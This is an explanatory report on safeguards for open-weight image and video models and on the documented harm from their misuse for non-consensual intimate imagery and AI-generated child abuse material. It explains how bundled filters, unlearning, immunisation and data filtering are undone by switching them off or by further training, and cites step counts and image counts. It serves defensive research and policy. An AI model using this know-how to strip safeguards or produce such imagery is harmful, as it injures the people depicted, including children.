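# Layered defences for open-weight image and video models whose built-in safeguards can be removed

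## What are open-weight models, and who stands between a model and a harmful image?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter on their own hardware. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that start at random values and are adjusted during training until the model does its job well. An image model has from several hundred million to many billions of them. The weights and a fairly short program for running them make up the whole model, so anyone who has both has what the developer had on the day of release. Taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have.

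People use open-weight image and video models for illustration, design, film-making and research. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit open release with spreading research and power more widely. Since 2022, people have also used altered copies to make sexual images of real adults and of children. Some developers ship their models with in-model safeguards. They filter the training data, apply unlearning (training meant to remove a concept from a finished model), or bundle a safety filter that checks each picture. Whoever holds the weights can change the model, so these safeguards may not last. The controls outside the model therefore matter: the rules of the sites that share models, marks that record where an image came from, databases of known abusive images, and the law.

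### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, mix it with random noise, and have the network estimate the noise. The noisy picture is x_t = a·x_0 + b·ε, where x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and a and b set how much of each goes in. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between ε and the network's estimate, over a very large number of pictures and at every level of noise. The network also receives the caption, so its estimates come to depend on the words.

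Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate that noise based on the user's text, removes a portion, and repeats, typically for tens of steps. (Some newer models train towards a slightly different target, but they also start with noise and proceed in small steps.) The program doesn't look up a stored picture. Different starting noise gives a different result, so running the same request twice produces two new files that no database already contains.

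A photograph can replace the text or accompany it. If the program adds only some noise to the photograph, the result keeps the pose and layout but changes the details. In inpainting, the model regenerates one region of a picture and leaves the rest alone, so an editor can use it to remove a stranger from a wedding photograph. Open models can now also animate a single photograph into a short clip (Cui, Wu and Zhang, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026).

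### Derivatives and adapters

The pictures in a diffusion model's training data strongly affect what it can draw, and further training on a smaller, chosen set shifts this, producing a derivative. Full retraining changes every weight and produces a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far less computing power. It freezes the base model and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices, replacing a matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while B and A with an inner width of 8 hold 16,000 in total. The resulting file, called an adapter, is small enough to train at home and share easily, and the user combines it with the base model when making an image.

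Most of what adapters can add is harmless, such as a drawing style or a particular car, but they can also add a real person's face. Cui and colleagues, summarising earlier work on derivatives, report that as few as 20 photographs of a person were enough. Anyone with a modest online presence has that many. The first face-swap tools required real technical skill and produced mostly images of famous women, and much of what has changed since is because so few photographs are needed. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, reported that users trained 446,000 adapters of all kinds with its tools in 2024.

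### Whose computer runs the model

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image models released in 2022, one run on its developer's servers and one with open weights. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the weights private. Registered users sent requests to OpenAI's servers, where filters screened both the prompts and the images, and OpenAI could suspend accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content. The filter ran on the user's own machine, where the user could switch it off, and nobody was in a position to enforce the licence.

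Casper and colleagues contrast open-weight models with closed ones, whose operators can monitor how people use them, patch them or withdraw them. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, a text model whose weights it released and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

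Still, running a model on a server lets its operator refuse requests but doesn't ensure that they will. In late December 2025, users of Grok, a closed model that xAI runs on its own servers, used its image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak rate of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Open-weight models often run on servers too, as hosted apps that people use through a browser. The operators of these apps could filter requests as OpenAI did, but few seem to. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of such apps on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, by the watchdog group AI Forensics, found evidence of checks on the output in 3% of them.

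Who holds a model's weights is a separate question from whose computer runs it. A local user holds the weights and runs the model on their own computer, so the main remaining obstacle is equipment. Cui and colleagues put the graphics memory needed at 8 gigabytes for a typical image model, which many gaming computers have, and at 24 for a video model, which many users cannot afford.

### The harm in question

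Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-generated CSAM) is sexual abuse material depicting children that has been made or altered with generative AI. Usage varies, and in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) count threats to make or share an image as part of the same abuse. They also explain that campaigners reject the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies that the person depicted consented.

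The two categories also differ in whether consent affects legality. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that a sexually explicit picture of a child is unlawful regardless of consent, so police and charities can build databases of known material and software can search for matches. An explicit picture of an adult may be lawful, and the image alone doesn't show whether the person consented. Methods that work against CSAM therefore only partly carry over to adult NCII.

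Ding and Suresh also point out that many of the tools that make NCII label their output as fake, and the people depicted suffer anyway. A label helps when the harm comes from deceiving the viewer, as with a forged political speech, but someone viewing NCII may already know that the image is false.

Image models are the test case for open-weight safeguards because they have the longest public record of harmful derivatives. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. People have also stripped the safeguards from thousands of open text models, but using one on a private computer mostly leaves no trace, whereas images circulate and victims and charities report them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge the harm from AI-generated content well documented, but data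 on how common and severe it is remain limited.

### One image along the chain

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph of herself, and an acquaintance decides he wants a nude version of it.

The history of that fake begins well before either of them does anything. A developer trains a base model, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion or one of the Wan video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and uploads its weights to a model-sharing platform. One such platform, Hugging Face, hosts more than 3 million models and 1 million applications for 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced the chipmaker's agreement to buy the site. A modifier, perhaps one enthusiast with a good graphics card, downloads the base model, trains a derivative on sexual images and uploads that. Someone else alters the derivative and uploads it again. Kamachee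 and colleagues draw this stage as a loop. A model can go through it many times, often across borders, until it is hard to say who made it.

If the acquaintance has the equipment and the patience, he downloads the derivative and runs it at home. If he has neither, he opens a hosted app. Hugging Face calls its hosted apps Spaces, and a July 2026 letter to the company from Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior minority-party member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, describes them as a way to use image tools directly in a web browser. The acquaintance may instead pay for a nudify tool, an app or model offered for this purpose. He then sends the result to a group chat or posts it on a content platform, meaning any service where people post or send finished images. The woman may hear of it from a friend or a stranger, or she may never find out.

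The outside controls apply at different points in this chain. A provenance mark is signed metadata or a watermark that records how an image was made. Hash-matching compares an uploaded file's fingerprint with those of known abusive images. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also matches slightly altered ones.

| Control | Where it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
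| Platform rules | Model-sharing platform and hosted app; for finished images, the content platform | Staff or software finding the model, app or image, and the company acting on it |
| Provenance marks | Software writes them when it makes the image; the content platform reads them | The maker's software adding the mark, and nobody stripping it |
| Hash-matching | Content platform, from the second appearance of an image onwards | Somebody having found and listed the first copy |
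| Law | Any link, from developer to sharer | A person or company that a victim or prosecutor can identify and bring to court |

When someone runs a model locally, the table lists almost no safeguards between downloading the model and uploading an image. No company sees the request or the picture. The law still applies, but it can be enforced only if someone finds out. The main checks on local users are therefore the model-sharing platform where they get the model and the content platform where they upload the image. Kamachee and colleagues call developers and model-sharing platforms the bottlenecks of the chain, because there are few of them and a great many users downstream.

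Other companies support this abuse from outside the chain. Ding and colleagues mapped 11 categories of technology that support it, several of which don't involve handling a model or an image. Search engines and app stores help people find the tools, advertising platforms promote them, and payment processors collect the money.

### Four kinds of user

The acquaintance in the example could be any of several people, and a control that stops one may not trouble another.

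The person making a harmful image might be acting on impulse. This kind of user, often a teenager, has no technical skill or plan, uses whatever a phone or browser offers, and depends entirely on someone else's server. Bengio and colleagues describe pupils using nudify apps on their classmates, and Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, link the ease of using mobile image-editing apps to reports of cyberbullying.

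Hobbyists run models at home, swap adapters and take some pride in the results. Cui and colleagues watched an anonymous image board for 41 days in early 2026 and found a small core of hobbyists supplying everyone else. The most prolific made 780 items. Other users posted photographs and requested images, and requests for people who were not celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. The suppliers also taught newcomers. Each hobbyist therefore gives many unskilled people the use of a local model.

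A nudify business offers a model, often an open-weight one, through a simple website or app and charges for the pictures. Ding and colleagues describe a trade worth many millions of dollars. Such a business can evade filters because it writes its own software. But because it needs customers, it has to advertise, take payments and keep a public address, each of which requires another company's cooperation.

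Organised offenders work with others, hide their activity and expect police attention. Kamachee and colleagues cite a case from early 2025 in which police made dozens of arrests connected to an international online community for AI-generated CSAM, which had hundreds of members. Such offenders keep their own copies of models, so deleting a model from a public site hardly affects them. People can move between these categories. A hobbyist who starts charging has become a small business, and a teenager can learn to run a model at home.

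### Five things a control may do

A control may prevent or delay someone making a harmful image, detect or remove the image, or punish its maker. People arguing about whether safeguards "work" often go wrong by treating these functions as one.

Prevention means that the harmful image is never made. A server can achieve this by refusing a request, at least when the user has no other way to make the image. Once weights are public, prevention across all users is no longer possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research aims, accepts this and asks for tools to trace harmful models in circulation because prevention alone cannot be relied on. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any safeguard built into a model, so the realistic aim is to make removal onerous.

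Safeguards can delay misuse by adding friction, the extra cost, skill, time or risk that deters some users without making misuse impossible. Its effect depends on the user. An hour's work may stop a teenager acting on impulse, but not a hobbyist who enjoys the work. Friction in one place can also cause displacement, where banned models or their users move to another site or tool.

Detection means noticing a harmful model, app or image, and by itself it changes nothing for the victim. Removal means taking the model, app or image down, which happens after the harm has begun. Ding and Suresh object that removal systems leave much of the work to the victim, who must find the images, report them and keep reporting as the tools produce more. Punishment comes last and requires a named defendant, though the prospect of punishment may deter people who have something to lose.

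The same measure can affect people differently. If a platform deletes a hosted app, the impulsive user can't make his image unless he finds another app. The hobbyist who saved the underlying model last month can still use it, and the deletion comes too late for the woman in the photograph, whose picture is already in the group chat.

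## How much protection inside the model survives once the weights are downloaded?

A safeguard inside an open-weight model can only delay someone willing to alter the model, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) offers a way to measure this. Let t₁ be the time a person needs to alter the model, t₂ the time it takes to make and check one image, and Q the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of the image they want. The safeguard holds against that person if t₁ + t₂ × Q is longer than they could reasonably spend. A cautious developer might set that limit at 20 years. Users of a closed model usually can't alter it, so its developer tries to make Q very large. The developer of an open-weight model has to make t₁ large, ideally close to the effort of training a model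 from scratch, because otherwise people will alter the model first and then need only a few attempts.

### Safety filters

An image model works without its bundled safety filter, and a user at home can switch the filter off, so t₁ is close to zero. Casper and colleagues therefore leave such filters off their list of safeguards for open-weight models, though they still think the filters are worth shipping.

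Built-in safeguards are worth shipping because many users never change the defaults. A built-in filter keeps unwanted sexual images away from those users. It also gives any company building an app on the model a ready-made check, though few of the hosted apps that AI Forensics audited seem to use one.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the weights themselves, so a user can't simply leave it out. But removing one concept can damage others, even if nobody attacks the model. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that requests for horses produce activations in a region of a diffusion model's internal space that overlaps with the regions for donkeys and foals. Let κ be the fraction of the horse region that other concepts share, and ε the highest chance that any request still yields a horse. Under assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves,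 they prove that the average disturbance to other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L, where L measures how sharply the pictures respond to a change in activations. If there is any overlap, erasing horses completely (ε = 0) therefore damages at least one other concept.

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen unlearning methods, and the results fit the proof. With STEREO, the most thorough method, the erased concept came back through indirect requests only 3.5% of the time, but the score for preserving neighbouring concepts was 18. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85 on preservation, but the concept came back 24.5% of the time. The tests used objects such as dogs and castles, not nudity. A developer who wants a model that can draw swimmers and classical statues but no nudes will probably still run into the same overlap between concepts.

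Later training can also restore what unlearning has suppressed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the new training data are unrelated to the erased concept. Researchers have therefore tried to make models resist relearning, an approach often called immunisation.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. One trains the model in the ordinary way, to estimate the noise in harmless pictures, so that it stays useful. The other uses pictures of the unwanted concept and rewards bad estimates. Because a model can give bad estimates while its inner layers still hold information that later training could recover, GIFT adds a second term that pushes the activations in each layer towards random noise. The full objective is L_max + β·L_noise, where L_max falls as the estimates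 get worse and β sets the weight of the second term. Each round on the unwanted concept starts from the weights left by the harmless round before it, which helps keep the two kinds of training from undoing each other.

A test on sexual content used 40 explicit images, divided between the defence and a simulated attack. The attacked model's output was checked after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps (small adjustments of the weights). The protected model produced noise or failed pictures at every check, but it could still learn harmless subjects. A model with ordinary unlearning quickly recovered the explicit content. IMMA, an earlier immunisation method, also blocked relearning but left the model bad at learning anything else.

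Kamachee and colleagues cite this result as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps", but the published comparison ends there, so the defence might fail soon afterwards or hold for much longer. The results for painting styles are a reason for caution, because GIFT blocked the style completely for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy pictures from the attacker's training set, though it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject. Training for 2,500 steps also takes little work. In the experiments of Creţu and colleagues, runs of a few thousand steps took well under an hour on one graphics card.

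The test also covered only one image model, from 2022, and one concept at a time, and the attack and the defence drew on the same small pool of explicit pictures. It doesn't show how well the method works with a larger or different set of pictures, with current image models, or with video. Abdalla and colleagues write that the method "does not guarantee full immunity". *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four other immunisation methods, using painting styles for the image generators, and found that protection often weakened badly when the later training differed from what the defender had planned for.

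GIFT needs examples of whatever it is meant to block, so developers can't test it directly on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), which mainly covers US law, reporting hotlines may hold CSAM and train detection software on it, but AI developers generally may not. Only the police may generate it to see what a model can do. Developers therefore test with harmless stand-ins or skip the test. Kale and colleagues add that hardly anyone has worked on a defence that would let a user teach a model about children or about adult nudity, but not both.

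### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead keep the concept out of the training data, so that anyone who wants it has to teach it to the model. In principle this should add more to t₁ than the other safeguards do. Casper and colleagues review the evidence from text models, which is mixed. Removing material on a whole scientific field seems to give lasting protection, while removing examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, does not. Sexual imagery doesn't clearly fit either category.

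Researchers have found abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Removing known abuse images from training data isn't enough to stop a model from generating new ones, because it can combine things it has only seen apart. Kale and colleagues showed this with a harmless example. They trained small models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses, and the models could still draw the combination. Thorn, a child-safety charity, therefore advises developers to remove pictures of children from any collection that also contains adult sexual content.

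Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data works. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best caught 94% of the children but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. They then trained image models from scratch, with and without filtering, on two public collections of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures. They estimate that the filter missed about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger.

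The test used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse material, which would have been unlawful and unethical to try to make. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks, and the model has to combine them with a child. Human raters judged the results. Without altering the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt, since 1 − 0.78¹² ≈ 0.95. The filter had some effect, because the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Further training on ordinary pictures of children then removed nearly all of the extra difficulty. Compared with the unfiltered models, a user needed one more attempt with the smaller collection and no more with the larger.

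A better detector would not have made filtering children out of the training data an effective safeguard. To imitate perfect filtering, the researchers took a version of Stable Diffusion and a cartoon character that first appeared a few months after its release. No description they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on 200 pictures of it, 87 out of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering out children gives "no protection to open-weight models". Filtering also harms honest users, since one of the filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds.

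Kamachee and colleagues cite the same study and still recommend filtering out sexual content, because it forces a user to do some training before misusing the model. They and Creţu and colleagues disagree partly about whom the filter should stop. Creţu and colleagues have in mind offenders who already break the law, share tools and are in no hurry, so an hour of training would hardly deter them. A teenager with a phone won't train a model. The two teams are also discussing different filters. Creţu's experiment filtered out only children, and its test pictures showed clothed people with visible faces. Teaching a model one cartoon character may be much easier than teaching it convincing adult anatomy in many poses. The best-known evidence on filters that remove nudity comes from what people did with three generations of Stable Diffusion.

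### The Stable Diffusion comparison

Stability AI trained the 1.x models, released between August and October 2022, on web images with little filtering. For version 2.0, released that November, it used an automatic classifier to remove adult content. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report doesn't describe how Stability AI handled adult content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives of each generation on Civitai and how many were tagged as sexual. Dividing the number of sexual derivatives by their ratio of sexual to other models gives the approximate number of other derivatives.

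| Base model | Adult content in the training data | Derivatives tagged sexual | Other derivatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.x | Little filtering | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 0.49 |
| SD 2.x | Filtered | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | about 27,600 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual derivatives fell about 200-fold between SD 1.x and SD 2.x, but this is weaker evidence for filtering than it seems, because most of the drop came from people building very little of any kind on SD 2.x. Other derivatives also fell about 81-fold, so the ratio of sexual to other derivatives fell only by a factor of about 2.5. Sexual models made up a third of all derivatives of SD 1.x and a sixth of those of SD 2.x.

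The filter's effect may be larger than the factor of 2.5, because it may also have helped to make SD 2.x unpopular. One forum user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". If hobbyists who wanted sexual content left, and so stopped making landscape and car adapters for SD 2.x too, then filtering also caused part of the 81-fold fall. However, users also complained that SD 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles, and it had a new text encoder, the part that turns the user's words into numbers. Any of these could have driven people away, and the counts can't separate their effects.

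The tags are also unreliable. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) reports that many adapters labelled non-sexual are specialised for sexual content, so the true ratios are probably higher, perhaps by different amounts for each model generation. A tag for sexual content also covers cartoons and consenting adults, so it is only a rough guide to NCII. SDXL's higher ratio is consistent with Kamachee and colleagues' suspicion that Stability AI resumed training on adult content, but they base that suspicion partly on the usage they are trying to explain.

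The main reason for caution is that SD 1.x remained available, so anyone who disliked the filtered model could keep using the older one. A filter on one model can shift misuse to another without reducing the total by much. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people who want sexual content pick the base model that makes it easiest, but weak evidence of how they would have fared with only filtered models to choose from. Some would surely have trained the missing content back in, and Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers got sexually explicit pictures out of SD 2.x despite the filtering.

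### What developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video model families and found almost no evidence about safeguards, even though these models are newer than the image models and their developers could learn from the image models' history. The report for Alibaba's Wan models has one sentence about filtering sexual content. CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had filtered and tested, but gave no details. Cosmos was the only family whose report described testing for sexual content. None of the ten reports mentioned unlearning, a staged release, or any test of what the model could do after further training, the most important test for open weights. Five of the families had licences that forbid NCII.

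A developer may filter its training data carefully without writing about it, and the review covered only reports in English. A brief statement that the data was filtered is also little evidence that the filtering worked. Alibaba's Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai and an archive of it, and 41% of the other video models. Without knowing what Alibaba removed, nobody outside the company can tell whether its filter was weak or users trained the content back in. Developers also have a reason to stay vague, since publishing details invites criticism.

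Some research published in 2026 is more open. *MONET* (2026), which describes a public collection of training images, reports that filtering removed 1.29 million images because they were missing from a vetted version of LAION and another 1.19 million because at least one of three classifiers flagged them, leaving 118.6 million. Outsiders can check and dispute such figures. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect a model's output, comes with its trained models and its safety labels for widely used image collections, though it excludes CSAM and NCII for legal reasons. Neither is a major video release. The video-editing paper *VicEdit* (2026) follows the older practice of disclosing little, with one sentence on filtering and a promise of licence restrictions. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers of image models don't usually disclose their training data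 in detail.

### What is left for outside controls

Creţu's t₁ measures the work it takes one person to alter one model, but only one person has to do that work. Once someone uploads a derivative, everyone who downloads it has a t₁ of zero, and the customer of a nudify app never handles the base model. A safeguard that took a month to defeat would delay the public by only a month if the derivative stayed online. The length of the delay depends on how easily people can find finished derivatives, which the platforms hosting them control. Removing derivatives is also more effective when the base model is hard to alter, because replacing them takes more work.

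New safeguards do not affect models already in circulation, including SD 1.x and Wan. Safeguards also cannot make a model distinguish adults who consented to nude images from those who didn't. Developers could block adult nudity altogether, but the reception of SD 2.x gives them little commercial reason to do so. Unless they do, protecting people from nude images made without their consent falls to the companies that host models, apps and images, and to the courts.

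## What harm have modified image and video models done so far?

Nobody knows how many abusive images there are, because people make many of them on their own computers and never post them. Researchers and charities count what they can see: models offered for download, search results, images that hotlines confirm, and reports from companies. Most of these counts have risen steeply since 2022. But some of the most quoted figures largely measure something other than AI-generated abuse, and few can be used to tell which model made an image.

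### From celebrities to classmates

Fake nudes are older than generative AI. Before 2022, a skilled person could make one with photo-editing software, and AI nudify tools spread from 2017. Kamachee and colleagues note, however, that early AI-made pictures were often easy to tell from photographs. Stable Diffusion's open release in August 2022 let anyone with a decent computer produce realistic pictures from a one-sentence description. At first, people misused it mainly to depict celebrities, whose faces were common in the training data.

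That limit lasted about a month, until DreamBooth appeared in September 2022. This method teaches an image model a new person from three to five photographs. Programs with menus and buttons soon let people use it without writing code, and Civitai opened that November. A school portrait or a few holiday pictures were now enough to target someone who wasn't in the base model's training data. By September 2023, the websites of 34 synthetic NCII providers were drawing more than 24 million visitors a month, according to the research firm Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

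The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and works to remove them, describes some of the harm in *Harm without limits* (2026). In a Spanish case reported in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging app Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

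Such cases establish the harm, but they provide little evidence about open-weight models in particular, because the user of a nudify app doesn't see which model it runs. Researchers have looked for a link between open-weight models and the harm by studying the places where people share altered models.

### Thirty-five thousand models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, used Civitai's data feed to collect every model that its uploader had given the site's celebrity tag. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Almost 200 more on Hugging Face bring the number of models close to 35,000. Four in five of the Civitai models were tagged as LoRA adapters. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image model that was also easy to adapt. By December, users were adding almost 2,400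 models of real people a month. These figures predate Civitai's ban on such models in May 2025.

The tag also covered people who weren't celebrities. Over 1,000 of the models also had a tag for Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. A small group uploaded many of the models. In all, 2,804 people had uploaded at least one, and one of them had uploaded 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, because users' tips for all these models totalled roughly $1,500.

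The finding that 96% of the models target women comes from a separate, smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from the two sites, excluding those with very few downloads. About 2,080 depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. Similarly, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in the larger collection depicted a woman.

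None of this shows how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and download counts don't show whether or how much people used each model. The tags are also a poor guide to uploaders' intent. About 15% of the 34,439 models had a mildly suggestive tag, and well under 1% had an explicit one, but Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people while allowing models of them, so uploaders had good reason to keep sexual terms out of their descriptions. The uploader's intent may not matter much anyway, because an adapter that teaches only a face can be combined with a derivative trained on sexual images. Even if a fan uploads an adapter for making portraits of an actress, someone else can use it to make NCII.

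Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied Civitai over the same two years and collected 231,000 models and 40 million images that users had posted. They classed about 15% of the adapters, roughly 33,000, as built to copy a particular person. That is close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues, although both studies relied on information from Civitai and its users.

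Wagner and Cetinic also report that the share of posted images that Civitai rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This figure reflects the tastes of the people who post on Civitai and can't be read as a measure of abuse. The label covers everything above the mildest of five ratings, including revealing clothes and violence, and they note that automatic raters wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Many of the images are cartoons (about 30% of the site's models have an anime tag). Civitai also prohibited sexual images of real people, so anyone who made one had a reason not to post it there.

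### Does sexual content stand in for abuse?

Research on video models has the same difficulty, because looking for NCII directly is legally risky and may add to the harm. Kamachee and colleagues therefore counted sexual content in general and assumed that a model's share of it tracks its share of NCII. They chose the ten open-weight video model families with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted search results for each family in three places: Reddit discussion groups, derivatives on Civitai and an archive of Civitai, and finished videos on Civitai. They then divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the non-sexual results. A ratio above 1 means the family appears disproportionately in sexual content.

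Only Alibaba's Wan 2.x exceeded 1 in all three places, with 2.54 on Reddit, 1.50 among derivatives and 1.04 among finished videos. The last figure is barely above 1 because Wan accounted for more than 90% of both sexual and other videos. Three more families exceeded 1 in one place each, Stable Video Diffusion on Reddit (1.90), LTX-Video among derivatives (2.33) and HunyuanVideo among finished videos (1.48). LTX-Video scored only 0.04 on Reddit, so the ranking depends heavily on which place is measured. There is good evidence that Wan dominates sexual video made with open models, but the evidence for the other three families is thin.

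Sexual content seems a reasonable proxy because a model that can draw realistic nudity can produce NCII once given a person's face. Kamachee and colleagues also considered whether cartoons might distort the ranking, but saw no sign that any of the ten model families was used mainly to make them.

In a rough test using the image-model data collected by Hawkins and colleagues, the proxy does badly. Judging by their titles, similar shares of the Stable Diffusion and Flux derivatives were for sexual content (3.7% and 4.8%). But 7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives depicted a real person, against 29% of the Flux derivatives. Ranking the two by openly sexual derivatives would have missed this fourfold difference. These figures don't refute the assumption, because a model of a real person isn't necessarily for NCII and titles understate sexual purposes. They do suggest that how easily a model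 learns a new face, which a count of sexual content doesn't measure, matters as much as how readily it draws nudity.

### What the British hotline has confirmed

The IWF has the most careful count for children. Its analysts check each image against UK law, so few of the items they record should be false alarms. In 2025 they confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports a total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024.

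The total rose modestly between the two years, but the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which means that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The IWF's analysts have the impression that some offenders switched from still images to video as open video models spread in 2025, but the IWF doesn't record this and writes only that the new models "may also have contributed".

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. The comparison leaves out video and uses 2025, a low year for still images, as its baseline. The pace in early 2026 was about 1.8 times that of 2024, which is still a large increase but smaller than the one measured against 2025.

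These totals also depend on where the analysts look and what the public sends them. The 8,029 items of 2025 came from only 491 reports, so finding one busy forum can change a year's figure. In an extreme case from 2023, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. They assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and found that just under 3,000 were.

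Most of the errors probably make the count too low. *Harm without limits* calls the visible material "only a partial view", because offenders also keep models and images on their own devices and trade them over encrypted connections. Some AI-generated images may be recorded as photographs, because analysts report that they can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never took place. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI accounted for 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. Any AI-generated images recorded as photographs would make that share too low.

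A count of files also doesn't measure the harm they do to people. The IWF follows the case of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and IWF analysts have found free adapters that offenders trained on those images so that others can make new ones. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the analysts counted 202 models, some built to reproduce identified victims. Hawkins and colleagues searched public sites and found no model designed to make realistic pictures of minors, so a study of public sites can miss a great deal.

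Under-18s in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked online. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which they believed the image was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and many children who are targeted presumably tell nobody.

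### What the American hotline's 1.5 million reports contain

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of reports connected with generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Very few of the 2025 reports were of AI-generated abuse images, so the jump that year does not show a similar rise in such images.

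| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
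| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | over 3,000 |

Amazon's 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 were all matches to known images of real victims, and none concerned AI-generated material, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. They entered the AI total because Amazon found the images while checking data it had gathered to train its models. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) said the company set its scanner to be over-inclusive, which produced many false positives. The reports contained no information that NCMEC could act on.

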